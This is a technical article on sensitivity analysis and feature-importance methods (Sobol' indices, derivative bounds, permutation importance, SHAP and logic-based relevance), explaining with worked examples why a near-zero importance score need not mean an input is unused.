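Ranking by the mean would put x₂ and x₃ level with an input the model never uses. Campolongo and colleagues later replaced the mean with the mean of the absolute values to prevent this cancellation, as Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) recount in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*. The standard deviation also reveals the problem, because effects can cancel only if they differ, but it doesn't show why they differ. The effect of x₂ depends only on where x₂ starts, while the effect of x₃ also depends on x₁.

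Smaller steps don't prevent the cancellation. For an input that varies uniformly over a range, the average slope is the average output at the top of the range minus the average output at the bottom, divided by the width of the range. The outputs in between don't affect it. With very small steps, all three inputs of the Ishigami function would have an average slope of zero.

Another weakness of large steps, according to Kucherenko and Iooss, is that Morris's method cannot correctly capture effects much narrower than the step. For example, sin(3πx) is zero at x = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so on a four-level grid every elementary effect is zero, and so are the mean of absolute values and the standard deviation. The analyst would see no sign that the output reaches 1 and −1 between the levels.

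### Dividing up the variance

Sobol' indices measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. To derive them, suppose that the inputs vary independently, and write f as a sum of terms that each depend on a particular set of inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average output at a given value of xᵢ, minus f₀. The interaction fᵢⱼ is the average output at given values of xᵢ and xⱼ, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern.

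Every term after f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Of any two different terms, at least one contains an input that the other lacks, so the product of the two averages to zero over that input. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance V of the output:

V = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

The first-order index Sᵢ = Vᵢ/V is the share of the output's variance due to the main effect of input i alone. The total-effect index Sᵢᵀ is the sum of every variance term that involves input i, including all its interactions, divided by V. On average, learning the value of xᵢ would reduce the output's variance by a share Sᵢ, while learning every input except xᵢ would leave a share Sᵢᵀ.

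For the Ishigami function, sin x₁ averages to zero, sin² x₂ averages to ½ and x₃⁴ averages to π⁴/5, or about 19.5. This gives f₀ = 3.5 and the following terms:

- f₁ = (1 + 0.1π⁴/5) sin x₁ = 2.95 sin x₁, with variance 4.35
- f₂ = 7 sin² x₂ − 3.5, with variance 6.13
- f₃ = 0
- f₁₃ = 0.1 (x₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin x₁, with variance 3.37

The other interactions are zero, and the total variance is 13.84. The main effect of x₃ is zero because, at any fixed x₃, the positive and negative values of sin x₁ cancel.

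| Input | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| x₂ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.24 |

The first-order indices match the theoretical values in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008). An analyst who relied on them would discard x₃, although nearly a quarter of the variance comes from its interaction with x₁. Moving x₃ from 0 to π raises the output by 9.7, or 2.6 times the output's standard deviation, when x₁ is π/2, and lowers it by the same amount when x₁ is −π/2.

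The same false negative can occur in partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input changes. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that such a plot is the average of the individual response curves. For x₃, the plot would be a flat line at 3.5, even though most individual curves bend steeply up or down.

An equivalent formula for the total effect is easier to compute. If Δᵢ is the change in output when a random draw replaces xᵢ, then

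Vᵢᵀ = ½ × the average of Δᵢ²

where Vᵢᵀ is the total effect before division by V. The factor of ½ appears because the output before and the output after are two independent draws from the same distribution, given the other inputs, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. Squaring prevents cancellation, and varying the other inputs between starting points brings in the interactions. Both inputs of XOR, for instance, have a first-order index of 0 and a total effect of 1 when their values are random.

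Dividing by V can change how important an input appears. In the lender's pool of 1,000 applicants, replacing an income at random flips 18 per cent of the decisions, so Vᵢᵀ is half of 0.18, or 0.09. The variance of the decisions is 0.9 × 0.1, also 0.09, so the total-effect index of income is 1. Income therefore explains all of the variation in the decisions, although the flip rate of 18 per cent makes its influence look moderate.

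*Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) explains that an input with a negligible total effect contributes to the output's variance neither directly nor through interactions. In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016), Roustant, Barthe and Iooss mention 5 per cent as a possible cut-off for screening.

### When small slopes are enough to dismiss an input

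A slope at one point reveals little about large changes. Small slopes everywhere do limit them, because a smooth function cannot rise far without being steep somewhere. Derivative-based measures make this precise with the mean squared slope over the whole input space:

νᵢ = the average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

To see how νᵢ limits the total effect, let u be the sum of all the terms in the variance decomposition that contain xᵢ. The variance of u is Vᵢᵀ, u averages to zero over xᵢ, and its slope along xᵢ is the same as that of f. A Poincaré inequality limits the size of such a function by its slopes. If g averages to zero over an interval of length L, then

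average of g² ≤ (L²/π²) × average of (g′)²

Applying this to u at each setting of the other inputs, averaging over those settings and dividing by V gives

Sᵢᵀ ≤ (L²/π²) × νᵢ / V

Sobol' and Kucherenko proved this bound for uniform inputs and a similar one for normal inputs, with the input's variance in place of L²/π². Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended the bound to a broad class of continuous distributions in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*.

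Suppose a lender's model produces a smooth score with a standard deviation of 0.3, the applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, and the mean squared slope of the score with respect to age is 0.000001 per year squared. The constant in the bound is 50²/π², or about 253, so the total effect of age is at most 253 × 0.000001/0.09, or about 0.003. Age therefore accounts for at most about 0.3 per cent of the score's variance, including its interactions with other inputs, and a lender concerned only with average influence could drop it.

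The bound can also be useless, because it can exceed 1 and no index can. The slope of the Ishigami function along x₃ is 0.4x₃³ sin x₁, and its mean square is 0.16 × π⁶/7 × ½, or 10.99. The range of x₃ has length 2π, so the constant is 4, and the bound is 4 × 10.99/13.84 = 3.2.

The bounds for x₁ and x₂ are 2.2 and 7.1, so they are no more informative. The bounds also rank x₃ above x₁, reversing their order by total effect. The inequality holds with equality for a function that rises once across its range as half a cosine wave. The x₂ term goes through four half-waves across its range, which multiplies its mean squared slope by 16 without increasing its variance, so its bound is 16 times its total effect.

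Kucherenko and Song (2016) derive an alternative bound in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*. They rescale the input to a variable t between 0 and 1 and weight each squared slope by ½t(1 − t), which gives less weight to slopes near the ends of the range. Because x₃ has its steepest slopes there, its bound falls from 3.2 to 0.87. The true value is 0.24. The new bound is below 1 but still far too high to justify dropping an input.

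A loose bound only prevents the analyst from dismissing an input, so it doesn't produce a false negative. Lamboni and colleagues tested their bound on a function with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten had much influence. One influential input had a total effect of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98. Four of the inputs with little influence had bounds of 0.014 or less, low enough to dismiss them. The analyst could then compute total effects for the remaining inputs.

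False negatives can occur when the inequality doesn't apply. The inequality requires that adding up the slopes recovers the changes in the output, which fails for functions that jump, such as ensembles of decision trees and the lender's approval rule. For that rule, sampled slopes would give income a bound of zero, although its total effect is 1.

Gaps in the data can hide an important input even when the model is smooth. Roustant and colleagues describe an input that takes values between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, but never between 1 and 2. A function could be 0 on the first interval, rise smoothly through the gap and be 1 on the second. Its slope would then be zero at every possible value of the input, although the output depends entirely on that input. Hooker and Mentch warn that saliency scores can be low at every observed point for the same reason.

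The ordinary inequality also fails for some heavy-tailed distributions, so *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) weights the slopes for these. Slopes can provide lower bounds as well, for example through the expansions in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021), and a lower bound well above zero proves that an input matters.

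### Permutation importance

Morris's method and Sobol' indices use only the model. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, also uses a table of cases with known outcomes. The documentation page *Permutation feature importance* for the software library scikit-learn gives this procedure:

1. Measure how well the model predicts the outcomes in the table.
2. Shuffle the column of one input, so that each case receives another case's value, and leave the other columns alone.
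3. Measure the model's performance on the altered table.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the results, and subtract this average from the original performance.
5. Restore the column and move on to the next input.

If the inputs are independent, the loss is the squared error and the model is correct, this score is twice the total effect. Here "correct" means that each outcome equals the prediction plus noise e that averages zero whatever the inputs. Before the shuffle, the average loss is the average of e². After it, the error in each case is e + Δᵢ, and its square is

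e² + 2eΔᵢ + Δᵢ²

The middle term averages to zero, so the loss rises by the average of Δᵢ², which is 2Vᵢᵀ. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) states this result for a model that predicts perfectly. For a correct model of the Ishigami function, x₁, x₂ and x₃ would score 15.4, 12.3 and 6.7, so permutation importance would detect x₃.

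If the model is wrong, the middle term may not vanish. In the earlier case where repayment has nothing to do with income, this term cancels Δᵢ² exactly, so income scores zero. An analyst who wants to know what the model uses can avoid this by treating the model's own predictions as the outcomes, which makes e zero. For analysts who instead want to learn which inputs are useful for prediction, the scikit-learn documentation recommends checking the model's performance first, because an input that scores low in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

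### Correlated inputs

Shuffling one column can create unrealistic cases, which force the model to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a table records sex and pregnancy, a shuffle produces pregnant men.

A test of the effect used simulated data with ten inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had equal weights. When all the inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other three equally weighted inputs, and often above an input with a weight 20 per cent larger. Someone who kept only a fixed number of top-ranked inputs could therefore discard a more influential one.

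Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a regression model of Boston house prices with pairwise interactions between inputs. Shuffling the residential zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220. With a correct model and independent inputs, the increase could not exceed twice the price variance, or about 169. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible combinations of inputs, the score fell to about 0.72, and zoning was no longer the top-ranked input.

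Correlation can also make shuffling scores too low, because correlated inputs are partly redundant. In a scikit-learn example using a breast cancer dataset with strongly correlated measurements, the scores taken at face value would suggest that every input is unimportant. In a linear model, an input's permutation importance is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so if the model spreads a coefficient of 1 evenly over ten copies of an input, each copy gets a hundredth of the score that a single input would have had.

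Conditional permutation avoids most of the extrapolation by shuffling an input only among cases with similar values of the other inputs. If groups of exactly matching cases are too small, the analyst can predict the input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. The analyst can also fit a new model without the input and measure how much accuracy falls.

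These methods measure different things. The table shows the score each assigns to the first of two inputs when the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, each input has a variance of 1, and the model is correct.

| Method | Question | Score, correlation 0 | Score, correlation 0.9 | Score, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shuffling | How much worse does this model predict if x₁ is unrelated to everything else? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
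| Conditional shuffling | How much does this model's accuracy depend on what x₁ adds to the other inputs? | 2 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Drop and refit | How much worse would a new model predict without x₁? | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The model gives x₁ the same coefficient throughout. As the correlation rises, x₂ predicts x₁ better, so x₁ varies less among similar cases and shuffling it among them changes it less. In a simulation that Borgonovo and colleagues repeated from Hooker's work, raising the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.9 reduced the true conditional score of each from 0.167 to 0.033. Both then ranked below an input with half their coefficient, which scored 0.044.

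A conditional score near zero can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the input, that using it doesn't improve accuracy, or that other inputs predict it well. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) generated an outcome as X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise, where X₄ was a slightly noisy copy of another input, X₃. Free shuffling identified both X₄ and X₅ as important. Conditional shuffling and drop-and-refit identified only X₅, which Ewald and colleagues consider correct because they count X₅ as the only input with information the others lack. But X₄ also has some, since its own noise affects the outcome. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, X₄'s conditional score should be about 1 per cent of X₅'s, although the two inputs appear symmetrically in the formula.

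Free shuffling had the opposite problem in the same experiment. The linear model included the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, where X₁ and X₂ were nearly identical and unrelated to the outcome. The two parts cancelled in the original data, but shuffling either input broke the cancellation and gave that input a positive score. The score correctly shows that the model uses the input, but it would mislead a scientist who wanted to know what affects the outcome.

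Drop-and-refit evaluates a new model, which may use the remaining inputs differently from the original. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a lender's model relies on income, and the data also include monthly spending, which closely follows income. A new model without income could predict repayment just as well by using spending instead. Income would then score near zero, even if the original model based every decision on it. Hooker and Mentch similarly found that temperature in bicycle rental data ranked high when they shuffled it in a fitted forest, but quite low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because season and month carry much of the same information.

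A low score for a replaceable input is useful to someone who wants to build a smaller model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the total effect to other loss functions and describes it as suitable for selecting variables. The modeler has to drop inputs one at a time, because two perfect copies both score zero and dropping both could remove essential information. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then refit the model.

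Correlation also undermines the variance decomposition. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) explains that its terms become correlated, so an interaction can make a negative contribution. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and an unused input, x₂, has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. If both are normally distributed, knowing x₂ reduces the variance of the output by 98 per cent, so x₂ has a first-order index of 0.98. That leaves only 2 per cent of the variance for x₁ to explain, so x₁ has a total effect of 0.02. An analyst applying the 5 per cent rule would therefore discard x₁, the only input the model uses.

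### An input that matters only to a few

Even with independent inputs and a correct model, an average can hide an input that decides the outcome for a small group. Suppose a lender's model uses income to decide on 990 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 90 per cent earn enough to be approved. The other ten have no credit record, and the model approves them only if they have been in their jobs for more than two years. Half of all applicants meet that condition, including five of the ten.

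Shuffling incomes changes about 178 decisions. Shuffling years in the job changes about five, so accuracy falls by 0.005 if all the original decisions were right. The total-effect index of years in the job is about 0.03, below the 5 per cent cut-off, even though it alone determines the outcome for the ten applicants without a credit record.

If an input affects the output in only a fraction q of cases, its total effect is q times the average variance it produces in those cases, divided by the overall output variance V. When the two variances are about equal, a 5 per cent cut-off removes every input that affects fewer than one case in twenty. More shuffles would make the estimate more precise, but the true average would still be small.

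The performance measure can also hide a small group. According to scikit-learn, the choice of measure can be critical when one class is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 transactions are fraudulent, and a model detects all ten from a single input without any false alarms. Shuffling that input makes the model miss nearly all of them and flag about ten honest transactions instead. Accuracy falls only from 100 to 98 per cent, while the share of frauds detected falls from 100 to about 1 per cent.

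An analyst who knows which groups matter can compute a separate score for each. Otherwise, the individual changes are worth keeping, since the method has already computed them. In the loan example, the changes from one shuffle have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.07. A standard deviation that large relative to the mean shows that the effect is concentrated in a few cases. Over 30 shuffles, the decision for each of the ten applicants would change about 15 times, and the other 990 would never change. Sorting the applicants by how often their decisions changed would put those ten at the top.

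## What a score near zero proves

If shuffling years in the job changes the model's decision on even one applicant, the model must use that input, because a model that ignored it would have returned the same output. But unchanged decisions don't prove that the model ignores the input, no matter how many the analyst collects.

Suppose an analyst queries a model f at a finite number of values of one input and gets the same output each time. Pick a value z that the analyst did not try, and a width w smaller than the distance from z to the nearest query. The function

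f(x) + A × max(0, 1 − |x − z|/w)

has the same output as f at every query but differs from it by A at z, and A can be as large as we like. Any score that the analyst computes from those queries is the same for both functions, whatever the formula, so it cannot rule out the spike.

If an input has only a few possible values, the analyst can try them all. If an applicant's region falls into one of six categories, six queries are enough to check whether changing only her region could change the model's decision. To prove that the model never uses region, the analyst would have to repeat those queries for every combination of the other inputs, and 50 yes-or-no inputs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. An analyst who can inspect the model may not need queries. For example, a decision tree that never splits on age does not use age. An analyst who can neither inspect the model nor try every combination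 has to assume something about the model.

### Assumptions that limit the hidden change

An analyst can bound the change that a set of queries missed if the output changes by at most L per unit of the input, a property called Lipschitz continuity. On a grid of queries with spacing h, every value between two neighbouring queries is within h/2 of one of them, so its output differs from the nearest queried output by at most Lh/2. If all the queried outputs are equal, the grid could have missed a change of at most Lh/2 from that shared output.

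If an input has a range of 1, the model has L = 10, and the analyst can tolerate a hidden change of 0.1, the queries must be at most 0.02 apart. That takes 50 queries, one in the middle of each of 50 equal intervals. Ten queries placed the same way would allow a hidden change of up to 0.5. Fewer than 50 queries can't give the same guarantee wherever they are placed, because each query limits the change to 0.1 only for values within 0.01 of it. In any gap that remains, a function with a slope of 10 could rise by more than 0.1 and come back down.

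When inputs are tested jointly, each additional input multiplies the number of queries by 50, so two inputs need 2,500 queries and five need 312.5 million. This assumes that L also limits the change in the prediction when several inputs move by up to one unit each. Testing fifty inputs one at a time would take only 2,500 queries, but it could rule out only the effects of changing a single input, so redundant inputs could still matter together.

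Queries alone cannot determine L, because the steepest slope between two queried points is only a lower limit on it. An analyst with access to a neural network's weights can calculate an upper limit, but it may be so high that the grid becomes impractical. The lender's approval rule has no finite L, because its output jumps at 40,000.

Other assumptions can require far fewer queries. If the lender knows that a higher income never counts against an applicant, equal outputs at the lowest and highest possible incomes prove that every income in between gives the same output. This takes two queries and works even if the model has jumps. If the response to an input is a polynomial of degree at most k, equal outputs at k + 1 different values prove that it is constant. The derivative-based bounds on Sobol' indices also depend on smoothness, but they limit an average effect rather than the largest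 one.

### Zero attribution and a steep response

*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes an axiom by Sundararajan and colleagues that requires a score of zero for any variable that a network's function does not depend on. The axiom does not imply the converse, that a score of zero means no dependence, but people who dismiss low-scoring inputs rely on it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, scores that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves. Scores are complete if they add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP produce scores with both properties.

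Suppose four lenders' models each score an applicant using only her income, which is 60,000. The baseline income is 30,000, and each model's score follows a straight line between neighboring points in the table. The applicant wants to know whether earning up to 5,000 more or less would change her result.

| Model | Output at 30,000 | At 55,000 | At 60,000 | At 65,000 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
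| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With a single input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 60,000 minus the output at 30,000. Earning 5,000 more would raise the applicant's result by 0.2 under B and D and leave it unchanged under A and C. An attribution of 0 or 0.5 is compatible with either effect.

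Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether income matters nearby. A and B have the same attribution, so the rule outputs "matters" with the same probability p for both. It is right about B with probability p and right about A with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. No rule based only on the attribution can do better, because the attribution contains no information that separates the two models.

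A sum of such functions, one for each input, extends the argument to many inputs. For integrated gradients, and for SHAP with independent draws, each input's score is then its own function's output minus that function's baseline output. The model's designer can therefore give each input any score and any behaviour near its present value, independently of the other inputs.

This construction needs two assumptions. First, the class of models must include functions that bend at other incomes without changing in the neighbourhood of the applicant's income. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood or, if it is a distribution, give some weight to values outside it. Without the first assumption, a zero can be strong evidence. For example, if a model is known to be linear and the input differs from its baseline, an integrated-gradients score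 of zero proves that the coefficient is zero.

The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, which is not complete, but leave-one-out can fail in the same way. When there is only one input and both methods use the same baseline, leave-one-out computes the same difference as integrated gradients, so it gives zero for both A and B.

The slope measures how the prediction responds to an infinitesimal change in income. At 60,000 it is zero for A and C and 0.04 per thousand of income for B and D, so it separates the models correctly here. It would still not show a steep rise that began at 61,000.

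The impossibility result proves that a pair such as A and B exists in any sufficiently rich class of models, but not that training often produces one. A real network with a near-zero SHAP score may well resemble A, but the score alone doesn't guarantee that. A score whose formula satisfies more axioms isn't necessarily better evidence that the network resembles A.

### Eligibility rules for cancer trials

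Bilodeau and colleagues point to a medical study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean no effect. The study, *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021), examined whether cancer trials exclude patients unnecessarily. Its program, Trial Pathfinder, used patient records to imitate completed trials of drugs for non-small-cell lung cancer. It selected the patients who met a given set of entry rules and calculated the hazard ratio for survival, which compares the death rates of two treatment groups.

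The inputs were the rules, and the output was the hazard ratio. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes a rule's Shapley value as the average change in the hazard ratio when that rule is added, over all combinations of the others. Many common rules had little effect by this measure. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* lists rules based on laboratory tests among them.

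A rule is either applied or not, so it has no small neighbourhood of values, and the impossibility theorem may not apply. But a rule's effects can still cancel when they are averaged. Suppose adding a kidney-function rule lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 in half of the orders in which rules can be added and raises it by 0.1 in the other half. Its Shapley value is zero, but a hospital designing a trial has to choose one set of rules, and in that set the kidney rule could raise or lower the hazard ratio.

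The study also measured what happened when several rules were relaxed together, which is better evidence than the individual scores. The number of eligible patients more than doubled, while the hazard ratio changed by an average of only 0.05. (*Harnessing artificial intelligence* reports this change as a reduction, but *The role of artificial intelligence* reports it as an increase.) If relaxing these rules together had a large effect, it should have appeared in this comparison. The result supports relaxing that set of rules in those trials, but it doesn't establish that each low-scoring rule could be safely dropped in every other combination.

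### Defining the question and querying the model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task concretely before choosing a method. Once the task is clear, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The paper considers tasks such as describing the model's behaviour near one case, finding spurious features, and algorithmic recourse, which means telling people how they could change a decision.

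For the applicant with an income of 60,000, the question was whether 5,000 more or less would matter. Two queries, at 55,000 and 65,000, distinguish A from B and C from D, which the attributions could not do. A radiologist could similarly test whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image by replacing only that label with another hospital's. If the output changes, the classifier uses the label.

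If the output doesn't change, the conclusion depends on what the analyst can assume. In the earlier example, with a range of 1 and L = 10, any hidden change of more than 0.1 must alter the output over an interval at least 0.02 wide. A random query therefore has at least a 2 per cent chance of landing in that interval, and 149 random queries have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the largest change is at the end of the range, the interval may be only half as wide, and the analyst needs 299 random queries. The grid needed only 50 queries to guarantee finding any such change.

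Recourse is especially hard to express as a single score. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that in general no attribution method can both point users towards a change that would alter the decision about them and avoid large jumps in its scores when the input changes slightly.

Suppose a model rejects rods between 9 and 11 centimetres long because they fit neither of two sockets, and a designer can change the length by at most 1.2 centimetres. The designer can get a 9.5-centimetre rod accepted only by shortening it, so a useful score for length would be negative. The score would be positive for a 10.5-centimetre rod, which has to be lengthened. If the score changes without jumps, it must be zero at some length in between, even though a change within the 1.2-centimetre limit would get a rod of that length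 accepted.

Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, among others. One possible solution they discuss is to report several attributions instead of one. For the rod, that could mean one arrow towards shorter lengths and another towards longer ones.

A low score is also weak evidence about the next model trained on the same data. If two inputs are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another run a model that relies on the second, so an accurate ranking has to differ between the two models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, and that the order of a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. This may make the ranking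 more stable, but the average no longer describes any one model, so an auditor who has to approve a particular model would still need that model's own scores.

### Inputs that belong to a minimal reason

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a different criticism of Shapley values, based on explaining classifiers with logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their present values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other inputs take. It is minimal if removing any input would lose that guarantee. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

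Equivalently, an input is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values could be changed to alter the prediction. An irrelevant input is therefore never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example with three yes-or-no inputs:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃)

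If x₃ is 0, the output is x₁, and if x₃ is 1, the output is x₂. For example, suppose a lender approves employees (x₃ = 1) if they have a steady income (x₂ = 1), and everyone else if they have savings (x₁ = 1). The lender approves an applicant who meets all three conditions.

Her steady income and employment together guarantee approval. So do her steady income and savings, because she would then pass whether or not she was an employee. These are the only two minimal sufficient sets, and together they contain all three inputs, so all three are relevant.

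To calculate Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva let each missing input be 0 or 1 with equal probability and average the output. The table shows how learning that the applicant is an employee changes this average.

| Already known | Nothing | Savings | Steady income | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output before | ½ | ¾ | ¾ | 1 |
| Average output after | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Change | 0 | −¼ | +¼ | 0 |

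Learning that she is an employee lowers the expected prediction if only her savings are known, because the model will ignore them, and raises it by the same amount if only her steady income is known. The two changes have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so they cancel, as with XOR, and employment scores exactly zero. Savings score 0.125 and steady income 0.375.

The example extends to larger models. The larger model combines any non-constant yes-or-no function, a copy of it that reads a separate set of inputs, and a switch that selects which of the two determines the output. If both sets have the same values and both functions output 1, the switch is relevant but scores zero. Huang and Marques-Silva use this construction to prove that such cases exist for every odd number of inputs from three upwards.

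### How often the two disagree

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no inputs. There are 65,534 such functions, each with 16 possible cases to explain, for a total of 1,048,544 cases.

| Disagreement | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant input scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
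| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |

The problem looks more common when measured by the share of functions than by the share of cases, because a function counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. The 4.1 per cent is more useful to someone worried about false negatives, but it is hard to apply to real models. The count gives equal weight to every possible table of outputs, and training is unlikely to produce them equally often.

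The proofs for larger numbers of inputs don't show how common the problem is either. For five inputs, the lower bound in *A Refutation of Shapley Values* guarantees that at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible functions have a relevant input that scores zero. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number could be far higher.

They also found that the SHAP software almost never ranked the inputs in the same order as exact Shapley values did. An analyst who uses the software therefore has to consider both its approximation error and what the exact score means.

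### Are Shapley values wrong, or do they answer another question?

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Their paper *A Refutation of Shapley Values* discloses that NeurIPS 2023 rejected it, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of their *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

Marques-Silva and Huang have a strong case against one claim made for Shapley values. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko as writing that the method's properties ensure that any effect of an input on the output will show up in the input's score. The employment example refutes this, because the input affects the output and still has a score of zero.

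The scores themselves are less clearly wrong. A Shapley value measures how the average output changes as inputs become known, while relevance concerns whether an input is ever needed to guarantee or change a prediction. Zero is the correct average for employment, so the score is adequate for someone who wants that average.

The main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* shows the reverse case, in which an irrelevant input gets a high score. The model outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. Changing any one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ flips the output, but changing x₁ alone does not. The only minimal sufficient set is x₂, x₃ and x₄. Yet x₁ has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

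That score is misleading as a reason for the output of 0, because x₁ is irrelevant to this prediction. But it does reflect the model's use of x₁ on other inputs. The output can be 1 only when x₁ is 0, so learning that x₁ is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. If x₂ were 1 and x₃ and x₄ were 0, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 would flip the output. A method that scored x₁ zero here would mislead an auditor who had to show that the model never uses x₁.

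Logical irrelevance thus requires more than that changing the input alone would leave the prediction the same, but it does not require that the model never use the input. In the lender example, changing only the applicant's employment would leave her approved, but employment is still relevant because she would be refused if she were not an employee and had no savings.

### Scores that respect relevance

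*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a replacement score that is zero for irrelevant inputs and nonzero for relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva base it on all minimal explanations, and acknowledge that it will be hard to compute for complex models. Marques-Silva and Huang later wrote that its relationship to Shapley values was unclear.

Changing what the Shapley formula averages can make its scores consistent with relevance. Let v(S) be 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Adding inputs can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel. An input therefore gets a positive score exactly when adding it makes some insufficient set sufficient, which happens exactly when the input is relevant.

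| Example | Ordinary Shapley values | Shapley values based on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lender: savings, steady income, employee | 0.125, 0.375, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Four inputs, all 0: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.17, −0.12, −0.12, −0.12 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The switch now gets a positive score, and x₁ in the four-input model gets zero. This suggests that the problem comes more from averaging outputs that can move in both directions than from the Shapley formula.

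The new scores count an input as relevant even if it matters only for one bizarre combination of the others, so in a large model nearly every input could be relevant. The scores would still differ in size, but the size reflects how often an input completes a guarantee, not how far it moves the output. A lender who wants to know which inputs matter most for typical applicants would probably learn more from an average over real cases.

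Computing the scores also requires proving that each set is sufficient, meaning that no values of the remaining inputs would change the prediction. For four yes-or-no inputs, an analyst can check all 16 combinations. With continuous inputs, no finite number of tests can prove sufficiency without a further assumption. Researchers in logic-based explanation therefore analyze the model's internal structure, using automated reasoning software or algorithms designed for particular families of classifiers.

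## How low scores are tested against known answers

A false negative is hard to spot because nobody knows which inputs a large network uses. Researchers can check a ranking indirectly by removing inputs in ranked order and watching how the output changes. They can also build a test case where they know which inputs matter, and count how often a method misses one.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test takes one case and a ranking of its inputs:

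1. Replace the top-ranked input with its baseline value and query the model.
2. Keep that input out, replace the next one as well, and query again.
3. Continue to the bottom of the ranking.
4. Average the recorded outputs. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a low average is better.

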